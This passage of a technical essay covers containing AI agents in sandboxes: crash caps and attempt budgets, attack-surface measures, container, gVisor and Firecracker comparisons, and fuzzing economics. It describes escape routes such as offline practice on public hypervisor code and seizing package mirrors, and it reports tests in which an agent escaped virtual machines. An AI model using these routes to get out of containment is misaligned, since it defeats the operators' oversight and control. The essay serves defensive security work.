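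| Cipher | Failed packets allowed per connection | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128-GCM and AES-256-GCM | 2^52 | 4.5 quadrillion |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 2^36 | 69 billion |
| AES-128-CCM | 2^21.5 | 3 million |

A computer that exceeds the limit on failed packets must immediately close the connection and process no more packets from it. A separate limit applies to the number of packets encrypted with one key, and the remedy is to switch to a new key. Switching keys doesn't restart the count of failed packets, which covers the whole connection. Similarly, under NIST's rules for phone codes, a new code doesn't give an attacker more attempts.

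The latest guidance on setting such limits is a draft from a research group that advises the internet's main standards body. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, Günther (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, gives this bound:

chance of at least one successful forgery ≤ v × (L + 1) / 2^103

Here v is the number of forgery attempts and L is the length of the longest message in blocks of 16 bytes. Write T for the largest chance of a forgery that the designers will tolerate. Rearranging gives the number of attempts they can allow:

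v ≤ T × 2^103 / (L + 1)

The limits for AES in QUIC use a target T of 2^-57, or about one in 144 quadrillion. For messages of up to 16,384 bytes, L is 1,024, so the allowance is 2^46 divided by 1,025, or about 69 billion, which matches the table. QUIC packets can in theory be four times as long, which lowers the allowance to about 17 billion.

The limit on attempts must be lower when the protection is weaker. In one of Günther's examples, T is 2^-50 and messages are about 1,500 bytes. ChaCha20-Poly1305 can then tolerate about 70 trillion forgery attempts, but a version of AES-CCM with a shorter, 64-bit tag can tolerate only 8,192. The shorter tag may still be fine for a connection that closes after the first failure.

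Anyone who runs many connections has to count attempts across all of them. The general bound for several keys is the risk for one key multiplied by the number of keys, and Günther forbids applying single-key limits to several keys. Günther also advises against treating the limits as permanent. The ChaCha20-Poly1305 result corrects an earlier analysis, and all the bounds assume that the underlying cipher has no weakness.

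### When a failed guess can be repeated

Some protections against memory bugs also depend on chance. Address randomization places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attack that needs a particular address has to guess it. Shacham and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured a version for 32-bit Linux machines that left 16 bits to guess, or 65,536 possibilities. Their attack on a web server took 216 seconds on average. These figures are out of date because today's 64-bit machines have room for far more positions, but they show why restarts matter.

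Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes. The server replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out one position at a time and needed about 32,768 guesses on average. A new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses. A ten-second wait before each restart would have lengthened the attack from 216 seconds to almost four days. Refusing to restart after ten crashes would have left the attacker with about a 1 in 6,500 chance of success.

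Memory tagging, which Arm offers in some of its processors, gives each small block of memory a 4-bit tag and checks it against a tag stored with the address that a program uses. Four bits allow 16 values, so with random tags a wrong access has a 1 in 16 chance of passing the check. The check is still very useful for finding bugs, because an ordinary bug usually recurs and is likely to be caught before long. But an attacker who can keep trying is also likely to get a wrong access past the check eventually.

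The table gives the chance that at least one guess succeeds if the system picks a new secret after each failure.

| Secret | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 100,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit memory tag | 6% | 48% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 16-bit address | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 78% |
| Six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The 4-bit tag stops 15 attackers out of 16 if the first wrong guess ends the session for good. If the program restarts after each wrong guess, more than half of them get through within 11 guesses. To judge this kind of protection, an operator therefore needs to know who or what restarts the program after a crash, and how many times.

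### Where the comparison with sandboxes fails

The calculations for codes, tags and addresses start from a known number of possibilities. People choose passwords in predictable ways, but researchers can measure how predictable those choices are. *The Science of Guessing* used a large collection of real passwords to estimate that they provide less than 10 bits of security against an online attacker working through many accounts, and about 20 bits against the best offline attack. Nobody has a similar collection of the undiscovered flaws in a hypervisor. The existing records cover flaws that people have already found and mostly fixed.

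Without that information, an operator can't divide a tolerated risk by a known risk per attempt, as the designers of QUIC did. How much a limit on attempts lowers the risk depends on the agent. The chance of at least one escape can't exceed the sum of the individual attempts' chances, even when the attempts influence one another. If every attempt has the same p, allowing a thousandth as many attempts cuts that upper bound to a thousandth, whatever p is. But if an agent tries its best ideas first, a limit removes only its worst ones and so lowers the risk less. Early guesses were likewise much more productive than later ones in the password figures. A limit lowers the risk more when the agent has to learn from thousands of failures before it makes any progress.

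A flaw in a sandbox also persists between attempts. A site can issue a new passcode after a failed guess, but an operator who rebuilds a sandbox from a clean copy reproduces the same bugs.

Offline guessing is a bigger problem, in my view of the evidence the biggest.

A cap on attempts at the boundary limits an agent's whole search only if the agent has nowhere else to practice. The software behind many isolation layers, including Linux, QEMU, Firecracker and gVisor, is public. An agent that can study or run a copy elsewhere can make its failed attempts there, where they don't count toward the cap, and may then need only one attempt at the real boundary.

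Escape attempts are also harder to count than failed logins. A login system can recognize a wrong password, but a malformed disk request may come from an attack or from an ordinary program with a bug. An operator can measure running time and count runs, crashes and refused requests, but none of these exactly matches the number of escape attempts. An attempt that resembles normal work won't appear among the crashes or refused requests.

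### Caps, lockouts and crash alarms for agents

Of the older rules that still apply, the most useful is probably to treat a crash as a failed guess. Ordinary work should rarely crash a sandbox, but agents in SandboxEscapeBench often crashed theirs while trying to escape. After a crash, a safer system stops the run instead of restarting it automatically, keeps the crashed sandbox for someone to examine, and restarts the task only within a fixed limit.

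That allowance has to carry over when the sandbox restarts. Resetting the count to zero for each new sandbox is the mistake that NIST's rule on new codes prevents. The count should also cover every copy of the agent, as Günther's covers every key. If each copy has its own limit of ten crashes, 20 copies can crash 200 times in total.

Where containment depends on secrets such as passwords, access tokens and memory layouts, changing them for each run makes anything the agent learned about the old ones useless. Rebuilding the sandbox from scratch also removes files that an earlier run left for a later one. Neither measure fixes a permission that is too broad, because the new sandbox will have the same permission.

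The operator has to enforce any cap from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change the counter. Firecracker, for example, can limit how fast a virtual machine uses its emulated disks and network cards. In the invented example, cutting the input rate from 1,000 per second to ten would reduce the 90-day budget from 156 billion inputs to 1.56 billion. To keep the chance of escape under 1%, p could then be as high as one in 155 billion instead of one in 15 trillion. The gap between what testing can show and what is needed would be a hundred times smaller, but still large.

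### What the limits cost

Such a cap may be impractical. Compiling a large program can require many thousands of system calls per second, so a limit of ten would make a coding agent useless. Rate limits are less disruptive when they apply to actions that ordinary work seldom needs, such as connecting to new addresses or repeating requests the sandbox has refused.

The amount of work lost by limiting runs is easier to predict. If the operator in the example ran 10 copies instead of 20, the attempt budget would fall by half. The agent could complete 120 runs a day, enough for one try at each of the 100 daily tasks but not for many retries. The operator would lose a lot of work for a small reduction in risk, given that the risk estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

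Crash alarms take less work but more attention. Suppose one run in 50 crashes for innocent reasons, such as running out of memory. At 240 runs a day, an operator who halted everything after each crash would do so about five times a day and would probably soon stop investigating. If innocent crashes were independent, an alarm that sounds only when all three tries at a task crash would almost never sound by accident. But an agent could crash twice on every task without setting it off, for a total of 18,000 crashes over the 9,000 tasks in 90 days.

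A daily limit on crashes across all copies works better here. If the alarm sounds at the fifteenth crash in a day, the agent can cause at most 1,260 crashes in 90 days without triggering it. Accidental crashes would set it off about once in 23 years if they were independent, but they come in clusters, so false alarms will be more frequent. For example, a faulty update might crash dozens of runs in an afternoon, though an operator would want to know about that anyway.

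Someone who plants hostile text in a file that the agent reads might get it to crash its sandbox repeatedly and trigger a lockout that stops everyone's work, much as an attacker can lock a user out of an account. The operator can reduce the damage by pausing one customer's tasks before pausing everyone's, but must still count attempts across all customers. An alarm limits attempts only if someone acts on it, as the warnings missed in 2026 showed, so the operator should decide in advance who has to respond. The operator should also decide in advance who may raise the thresholds, because pressure to keep the service running will tend to push them up.

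## Listing what the agent can reach

A cap on attempts works only on routes where the operator counts attempts, and a test gives evidence only about the routes it exercises. Neither covers a route the operator has overlooked, so the operator needs a full list of the routes the agent could attack.

### Drawing up the list

It is best to start the list inside the sandbox, with the agent's own permissions. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example works in a virtual machine that shares a folder of source code with the host. The agent downloads software from a package mirror (a server that holds copies of public packages) and has an access token for the company's code server. The list of what it can reach would have at least six parts.

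| What the agent can reach | What to record | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Which calls the kernel accepts, and with which arguments | A filter that covers only some parts of a program |
| Virtual devices | Every emulated disk, network card and display | Devices that are on by default and that nobody uses |
| Shared files | Every folder visible on both sides, and who can write to it | Programs outside that later open or run what the agent wrote |
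| Network paths | Every address and port that answers | Services on the host itself |
| Credentials | Every password, key and token, and what it permits | Tokens that work for more than the current task |
| Supporting services | Package mirrors, proxies, logging, the program that controls the agent | What each service can reach in turn |

A package mirror, or a proxy that forwards the agent's web requests, usually has more network access than the agent does. An agent that takes control of one gains that access, which is roughly how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in 2026.

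The program that controls the agent belongs on the list because it reads whatever comes back from the sandbox. Rashidi confirmed two patched flaws in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. One let a hostile project extract data, including access keys, before the user had agreed to trust it. Rashidi also describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had posted on GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass, so an operator shouldn't rule out a route just because a list of forbidden commands includes the obvious one for it.

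Some entries are hard to find because they came with another program. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an agent that escaped a virtual machine through the library that provided the machine's network connection. The tester, who works for a security company, had not known what that library was. The agent also found that it could reach a print server on the host over the virtual machine's network.

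Documentation is a poor basis for the list because the running system may differ from it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov inspected five sandbox products as they ran with default settings. The container-based product had a "privileged" setting written into its code, which switched off the system-call filter that the container software Docker normally applies. In a microVM product, the main thread had no system-call filter, but the other 32 threads did. Earlier checks had missed those filters because they looked only at the main thread.

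Counting names can also mislead, because a listed file can't always be opened. The container showed 268 device files, but the researchers could open only 4 of the 25 they tried. One of the microVMs showed 170, and they could open 24 of the 25 they tried.

They also ran 28 checks for host information that a program could read from inside. The container exposed ten pieces, including the serial numbers of the host's disks, while gVisor exposed two and Firecracker none. An agent that knows the host's exact kernel version can look up which published flaws to try, although a leak of this kind is not itself an escape route.

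### What the published measures count

The best-known measure of an attack surface comes from Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*. They look for the points where data enters or leaves a system, and sort what an attacker can use there into methods (pieces of code), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each one contributes

damage potential ÷ effort

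to the total for its group, so the result is three numbers. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to use it. Suppose an evaluator gives administrator privileges a value of 5, open access an effort of 1 and access with an administrator's login an effort of 4. A method that runs as administrator then contributes 5 if anyone can call it and 1.25 if only administrators can.

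The measure suits the mixed list above because it can cover a token, a shared folder and a network port together. But somebody has to choose the values, and an effort value that made sense for a person may be too high for an agent. The measure also ignores how much code lies behind each entry point, so a channel that leads to fifty lines of code can count as much as one that leads to fifty thousand.

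Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, measure that code directly. They start with a map of which functions in the kernel call which others. They mark the functions an attacker can call (the entry functions) and the functions that would stop an attacker from going further, such as checks for administrator privileges (the barrier functions). The attack surface is every function that an attacker can reach through a chain of calls that starts at an entry function and passes no barrier. Its size is

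sum of μ(i) over every reachable function i

where μ can be the function's lines of code, a score for its complexity, or simply 1 if the function had a published flaw in the past seven years and 0 if not. Opening another entry point can never lower the result, and adding a barrier can never raise it.

For a sandboxed program, the entry functions are all the system calls. Kurmus and colleagues leave out drivers for hardware that the machine doesn't have, which makes their figure more realistic than a count of all the kernel's code. They assume that the hardware and its built-in software are trustworthy, and they measure only the kernel, so their figure would not include a package mirror. The map may also include chains of calls that no real input can trigger.

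They warn against relying on the version that counts past flaws. People search the most used parts of a kernel hardest, so published flaws are a biased sample. A function with many known flaws may have more undiscovered ones because its author was careless, or fewer because somebody has since reviewed it thoroughly.

The simplest measure is the number of system calls that a filter allows, which an operator can read from a running machine in minutes. This count doesn't reflect how much code each call leads to, or limits on the call's arguments, which Firecracker's stricter filter also checks. It also leaves out virtual devices, files, credentials and services.

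### An ordinary container, gVisor and Firecracker

Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark, so comparisons must rely on indirect measures like these. The 2020 figures below come from *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* and the 2026 figures from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
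| Host system calls allowed, 2020 (of about 350) | About 306 | 53, or 68 with host networking | 36 |
| Host system calls allowed, 2026 | 361 (Docker's default) | 84 | 55 |
| What makes those calls | The agent's own programs | gVisor's substitute kernel | The virtual machine monitor |
| Lines of host kernel code exercised, 2020 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Published flaws, 24 months to May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
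| Of those, flaws that could allow an escape to the host | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The call counts rise between the two dates for all three designs. Some of the rise may come from different ways of counting, but the software has changed so much since 2020 that an operator shouldn't reuse a figure from that year.

The counts also describe different stages of an attack. In a container, the agent can make all 361 calls from the start. With gVisor, the agent first has to get past the substitute kernel, which in 2020 handled 237 kinds of call itself and needed only 53 from the host. With Firecracker, the agent can make the 55 host calls only after taking over Firecracker. Before that, it faces Firecracker's virtual devices and KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, and the system-call count includes neither.

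This is the main argument for the design. *Firecracker* describes the design as moving the critical boundary from the operating system to one supported by hardware and completed by comparatively simple software. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) puts that software at 50,000 lines of code, 96% less than QEMU, the program that usually imitates devices for KVM. Amazon's engineers achieved most of that reduction by leaving out devices that short cloud jobs don't need, such as USB ports, displays, speakers and microphones.

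Andronchik and Lokhmakov put Firecracker at about 85,000 lines of code by 2026. That is still a small fraction of QEMU's size, and a team could realistically read all of Firecracker's code.

Eleven published flaws across five engines are too few to rank the engines. One microVM engine, libkrun, has no published flaws, but it also has no public fuzzing and few users. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely reason it has no published flaws is that nobody has looked for them. Over the same 24 months, the Linux kernel, which containers share with the host, had about 3,500 published flaws.

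### More isolation can exercise more kernel code

The row for host kernel code is the odd one in the table. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* ran simple processor, network, memory and file workloads for ten minutes each and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once. A program with no isolation exercised 63,163 lines, fewer than any of the three sandboxes. gVisor exercised slightly more than an ordinary container, even though it is designed to handle system calls outside the host kernel. Firecracker's filter allowed about 88% fewer system calls than the container's, but Firecracker exercised only 15% fewer lines.

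Isolation requires additional kernel code. Containers add code for virtual networks and layered file systems, and in these tests Firecracker and gVisor both used KVM, which an ordinary container never uses. Much of the extra code was in branches of functions that ordinary programs also use, rather than in new functions. gVisor has its own networking software, but the host still checks and forwards the packets. In the network test, gVisor used about 19,000 lines of the host's networking code, compared with about 20,000 for the container and 12,000 for Firecracker.

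So an agent running in a microVM or on a substitute kernel can still reach the host kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), which measures isolation through the kernel locks that workloads share, likewise starts from the premise that containers, gVisor and Firecracker all depend on the host's operating system.

gVisor may still be safer than a container, because the experiment recorded only the lines of code that ordinary work uses. An agent looking for a way out will try unusual inputs that reach other code. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* says that simple workloads give only a hint about security and that the total code reachable from each platform still needs study.

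The agent's control over the code also matters, and a line count doesn't measure it. In the memory test, the container called one of the kernel's memory functions more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. The container called it whenever the program inside asked for memory. Firecracker called it to manage the virtual machine's own memory, not in response to the program's requests. The function is therefore much harder to attack from inside Firecracker, because the agent has little control over when it runs or what values it receives.

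### Removing what the agent doesn't need

Linux distributors don't know how customers will use the system, so they switch on almost every feature. Kurmus and colleagues built a tool that records which kernel features a workload uses and then produces a kernel without the rest. Doing this by hand would require going through more than 11,000 settings. They tested the tool on a web server with a database and on a workstation that served files over a network. The attack surface shrank by 50% to 85%, depending on the case and the measure, with no loss of speed or stability.

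*A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018) gives an example of what such a reduction can prevent. One well-known kernel flaw is reached through a system call that the Apache web server never made in the workload the researchers studied. Blocking the call would have protected the server from that flaw, even before anyone knew it existed, without removing anything the server used.

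Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked how many of 14 kernel features used in past exploits were available inside each sandbox. They found 5 in gVisor, 7 in the Firecracker product and 11 in the container, which had its filter switched off. The other two microVM products had 11 and 12, no better than the container. The comparison is rough, because most of these features in a microVM lead to the virtual machine's own kernel, and the agent would still have to get from there to the host. But it shows how much products of the same type differ. One of the microVMs gave programs inside it access to the interface for running further virtual machines, which few agents need.

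The kind of kernel trimming that Kurmus and colleagues did would work poorly for a coding agent. A web server does much the same thing every day, so a recording of its work is a good guide to what it needs. A coding agent may have to compile and run almost any program, so a kernel trimmed to fit its past tasks would break some of its later ones. Docker's default filter blocks few system calls for a similar reason.

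Devices, credentials and network access are easier to cut. No coding agent needs a sound card, and few need a display. In the invented example, the operator could replace the token for the whole code server with one that works only for the current project and expires when the run ends. The operator could also run documentation tasks, which need no compiler, in a much tighter sandbox than other tasks.

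### Virtual machines against agents in 2026

Schneier quoted the verdict of the Trail of Bits test. The company had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and had it try to break out of an ordinary virtual machine that used KVM and QEMU on a Linux computer. The tester counted three escapes.

In the first case, the agent crashed the host after about an hour. The tester counted this as an escape because the attack would probably have worked after some revision. Under the broad definition, any crash of the host is already an escape.

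The tester then installed all the available updates, and the agent got out again. For the third round, the tester rebuilt QEMU and its networking library from the newest source code, with only the features the machine needed. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches that failed, and escaped using previously unreported flaws.

Against Firecracker, the agent again crashed the host but did not otherwise escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time but called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". The crash came from Linux kernel flaws that kernel developers had already fixed, so an up-to-date host might have survived those attempts.

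Results from one tester on one computer aren't enough to estimate p. The host ran an older edition of Linux with some processor protections turned off, and the agent could download source code and research papers freely. The report on the test doesn't give the number of attempts or the length of the Firecracker run. The test does show that an agent can find new flaws in a current, trimmed-down virtual machine within a day, so the absence of known flaws is no longer much evidence that such a machine will contain an agent.

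### Whether half the surface means half the risk

Halving a layer's attack surface probably reduces its per-attempt escape probability, though not necessarily by half. Less code usually contains fewer flaws, and a tester with a fixed number of inputs can send twice as many to each interface if there are half as many interfaces. If the half removed consists of unused features, the probability may fall by more than half. Developers mostly fix what users report, as Kurmus and colleagues point out, so flaws survive longest in features that few people use.

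The Trail of Bits test contains a small example in favor. The agent could not use one of the flaws it found in QEMU because the machine ran without a display.

But the agent can also concentrate its attempts on the interfaces that remain. Suppose a layer has ten interfaces and the agent spreads its inputs evenly among them. One interface has a flaw that one in 100,000 of the inputs sent to it would trigger, so p is one in a million overall. The operator doesn't know where the flaw is and removes five interfaces at random. Half the time this removes the flaw and p falls to zero. Otherwise the agent sends twice as many inputs to the flawed interface and p doubles, so on average p doesn't change.

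The benefit of removing half the interfaces depends on how many attempts the agent has. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of an escape is about 0.1% both before and after the cut. With ten million, it falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, because an agent with that many attempts will almost certainly find the flaw if it is still there. If each interface had its own cap on attempts, removing half the interfaces would halve the risk even for an agent with few attempts, because it could not move its spare attempts to the remaining ones.

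Containment against an agent with a very large budget therefore depends on whether the agent can reach any flaw. If flaws occur independently and evenly throughout the code, and the reachable code contains m of them on average, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−m). The next table shows what happens when an operator removes 90% of the reachable code.

| Average number of flaws before the cut | Chance of at least one before | Chance of at least one after |
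|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |

The risk falls roughly in proportion to the amount of code only in the last row. Where flaws are common, the agent is still more likely than not to have a way out after nine tenths of the code is removed. Flaws seem to have been common in the third round of the Trail of Bits test, because the agent found several new ones in a virtual machine that the tester had already cut down.

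Real flaws are not spread evenly either. A small surface limits the code that an agent can reach, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov put it, but not the rate of bugs in that code. In 2020, Amazon Science listed the PCI bus, a standard way of connecting devices, among the features that Firecracker left out. One of the two Firecracker flaws published in 2026 was in PCI support, which developers had added since. The other was in the jailer, a wrapper meant to confine Firecracker itself. A description of the original, minimal design would have led an operator to overlook the PCI code and trust the jailer.

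Reducing the surface is still worthwhile, especially when it removes an entire device, service or credential without hindering the agent's work. But an operator who cuts the surface by 90% can't assume that p has also fallen by 90%. The remaining interfaces need their own tests, and the agent will be able to make more attempts on each one.

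## Testing the boundary by fuzzing

Fuzzing is the usual test for kernel and hypervisor interfaces, and defenders can already produce enough inputs to match an agent. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that Google's fuzzing service for open-source software was processing ten trillion inputs a day for 47 projects. That averages about 213 billion per project per day, more than the 156 billion that the agent in the invented example could send in 90 days. A hypervisor handles inputs more slowly than a small library does, but the comparison suggests that volume isn't the main obstacle. How useful the inputs are depends on which flaws the fuzzer can trigger and whether it detects them when it does.

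### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A coverage-guided fuzzer repeats a short loop:

1. The tester supplies some seeds, which are valid inputs such as ordinary image files.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, deleting a stretch or splicing in part of another seed.
3. It runs the target program on the result. Extra code in the target records which branches (the points where a program chooses between paths) the input exercised.
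4. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. If a detector reports a failure, the fuzzer saves the input for somebody to examine.

Step 4 can greatly reduce the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program reads a file only if it starts with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion guesses on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer can keep that byte and guess the next. It then needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the feedback doesn't help, and the fuzzer still needs about 4.3 billion guesses.

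Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, call this kind of tool "gray-box". A black-box fuzzer gets no feedback from inside the program. A white-box fuzzer analyzes the code and solves equations to find an input for each path. This method can handle the four-byte comparison but takes much more computing per input. Two popular gray-box tools are AFL, which runs a whole program, and LibFuzzer, which feeds inputs directly to one part of it.

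A fuzzer's detectors matter as much as its inputs. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer often keeps running, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes will miss the error. Testers therefore build the target with sanitizers, which insert checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The Linux kernel has its own sanitizers, and syzbot, Google's automated system for reporting Linux bugs, labels its findings by detector. The detectors cover memory errors, use of uninitialized data, data races, memory leaks, deadlocks and tasks that hang.

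### Fuzzing in public projects

In 2017, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running ten trillion inputs a day and had found just over 1,000 bugs in five months. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google used more than 25,000 machines to fuzz both its own software and open-source projects.

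For kernels, the main tool is syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer that generates sequences of system calls. It works from written descriptions of the calls, because random bytes would rarely form a request that the kernel accepts. syzbot continuously builds new kernels, runs syzkaller on them and emails the results to developers. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, counted more than 13,500 bug reports since 2017. Nogikh (2026), in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*, put the current rate at about 1,500 new findings a year.

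Hypervisors are harder to fuzz. An agent inside a virtual machine attacks KVM by running instructions that KVM has to handle, but random instructions tend to break the guest before they test anything useful. Nogikh and colleagues therefore put a small fixed program inside the guest. The fuzzer sends it commands and mutates only their parameters, so the guest keeps working while the fuzzer tries features such as nested virtual machines. This method became available for x86 processors, which most servers use, only in 2025. syzkaller also tests the interface that host programs use to control KVM, which an agent can't normally call from inside a guest. The total number of KVM bugs found is therefore a poor measure of how well the guest's side has been tested.

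The number of bugs still open varies across the Linux kernel. In June 2022, *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?* (2022) counted 888 open reports for the whole kernel, 577 of them more than a year old, though many old reports concern bugs since fixed. Recent reports on single subsystems show far more fixed issues than open ones. *Monthly virt report (May 2026)* (syzbot, 2026) listed 6 open and 61 fixed issues in the kernel's virtualization code. *Monthly bpf report (Jul 2026)* (syzbot, 2026) listed 11 open and 330 fixed in BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel. Neither report listed a new finding for the 31 days it covered.

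A month with few new reports can mean that little is left to find, but it can also mean that known bugs are hiding others. While a bug is open, syzbot groups similar-looking crashes under it, as Google explains, so a new flaw that causes a similar crash may get no report of its own. Handa (2026) points out in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that a minor bug in one module can prevent the discovery of critical bugs in others. The comment was part of a debate about developers' declining interest in fixing syzbot's findings. Google now has AI draft some of the fixes, and developers had merged nine of them by early August 2026.

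Fixes also take time to reach the kernels that servers run. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2023) listed 421 open bugs for one long-term version of Linux and 388 for another. Between 17% and 23% of those bugs occurred only in long-term versions, probably because nobody had copied the fixes to them. An operator should therefore check the bug list for the host's own kernel version, not just the list for the newest version.

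### What more machines can find

Böhme and Falk studied how fuzzing results change with the number of machines. They fuzzed 294 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
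| 6 others, including a network analyzer and a video library | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program) | 10 |

They simulated running the fuzzers on thousands of machines by dividing the times recorded in each run by the number of machines. For example, the events of a six-hour run, compressed into 45 minutes, represent what eight machines would do in 45 minutes if they shared every discovery instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do somewhat worse, so the results overstate the benefit of adding more.

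Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. In the OSS-Fuzz programs, one machine took almost six hours to make 166 of the fuzzing runs crash, while 512 machines would have taken less than a minute.

Finding additional flaws in the same amount of time took many more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries, whether Böhme and Falk counted crashes or newly covered code. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line relating discoveries to doublings explained more than 98% of the variation. If one doubling finds one more bug, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many machines.

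Three of the six programs tested with AFL were worse than that, because even repeatedly doubling the number of machines didn't keep new seeds coming at a steady rate. For the network analyzer, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. But in the program fuzzed for 90 days, coverage unexpectedly started to climb faster partway through. Coverage that has flattened can therefore start rising again, and an operator who stops at the first plateau may miss the later gains.

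The evidence is stronger for code coverage than for flaws. Only the 25 programs in the test suite had vulnerabilities that the researchers could count individually, and LibFuzzer stopped each run at its first crash. The researchers also removed the seeds supplied with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because those seeds were so good that fuzzing found almost nothing new after the first few minutes. The curves therefore mostly describe fuzzing from scratch, whereas a well-tested hypervisor starts on the flat part of the curve.

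### Why flaws of different rarity produce this curve

Böhme and Falk explain the result with a model borrowed from ecology. Each flaw is a "species", and each input is like an animal that a biologist catches at random. Common species turn up early, and rare ones may take years. Write p_i for the chance that one input triggers flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of different flaws found is

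S(n) = sum over all flaws i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each term in the sum applies the formula for repeated attempts to one flaw, so it rises from near zero to nearly 100% as n passes 1/p_i.

In a hypothetical program with seven flaws, one input in a million triggers the most common flaw, one in ten million triggers the next, and so on down to one in a trillion for the rarest.

| Inputs | Expected number of flaws found | Chance of finding the one-in-ten-billion flaw |
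|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.7 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 3.7 | 9.5% |
| 10 billion | 4.7 | 63% |
| 100 billion | 5.7 | 99.995% |

Running ten times as many inputs finds only about one more flaw, but it makes finding any particular flaw that is still unlikely to be found almost ten times as likely. Only the total number of inputs matters in this model, so ten times as many machines will find the first 2.7 flaws in a tenth of the time.

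Böhme and Falk simulated programs with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 species whose rarity varied in a similar way. With 1,000 species, the number of new discoveries rose in nearly a straight line with each doubling. With one species, it rose slowly at first, then steeply, then leveled off. The exponential growth in testing effort therefore depends on having many flaws of very different rarity. If all the flaws were equally rare, a fuzzer would find hardly any for a long time and then most within a fairly short period.

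Real bugs differ this much. On syzbot's list of kernel bugs with fixes, one bug had caused 423,169 recorded crashes, while several others had caused one each. Only part of that difference comes from how long each bug stayed open.

The slow curve shouldn't reassure an operator much, because it describes how many flaws a large search will find, and an agent needs only one.

### An attacker with twice as many machines

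Böhme and Falk use an invented case to show how much computing it takes to find new bugs by fuzzing. Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding bugs. It then runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzers now spends a month on five million machines. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding a new critical bug at about 15% or less. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as the defender, would find at most five new critical bugs.

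The 15% looks too low for their own example. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase (log 2 ÷ log 100). If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find about 0.75 on average (5 × 0.15), which implies a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one. The 15% is correct for any particular one of the five bugs, but an operator who wants to know whether the attacker will find any bug should use the higher figure.

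Even so, the defender has the advantage in this illustration. An attacker needs vastly more computing to find several new bugs, and few attackers could rent 250 million machines. The advantage disappears if the defender doesn't install the fixes, because the attacker then only has to find the same bugs again. That takes no more computing than the defender used, and much less if somebody has published a description of the bugs.

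Sharing seeds also made a large difference in a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk. Without it, 32 gray-box fuzzers together did little better than 32 black-box ones. Copies of an agent might gain similarly from exchanging notes, so separating them should make a large search less productive.

The illustration assumes that the attacker and the defender use the same fuzzer. Security researchers who commented on the paper questioned whether adding machines was the right approach. One noted that better mutation and feedback can reduce the work needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. In the model, using a different fuzzer changes p_i for every flaw.

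Suppose a defender's fuzzer triggers a flaw once in ten quadrillion inputs. At ten trillion inputs a day, all on that one program, the fuzzer has about a 31% chance of finding the flaw in a year. An agent that reads the code might have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it per run, which would give it a 63% chance over 1,000 runs. We can therefore learn almost nothing about that agent's chances from the quadrillions of inputs the defender has tested.

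### Old flaws that AI models found in fuzzed code

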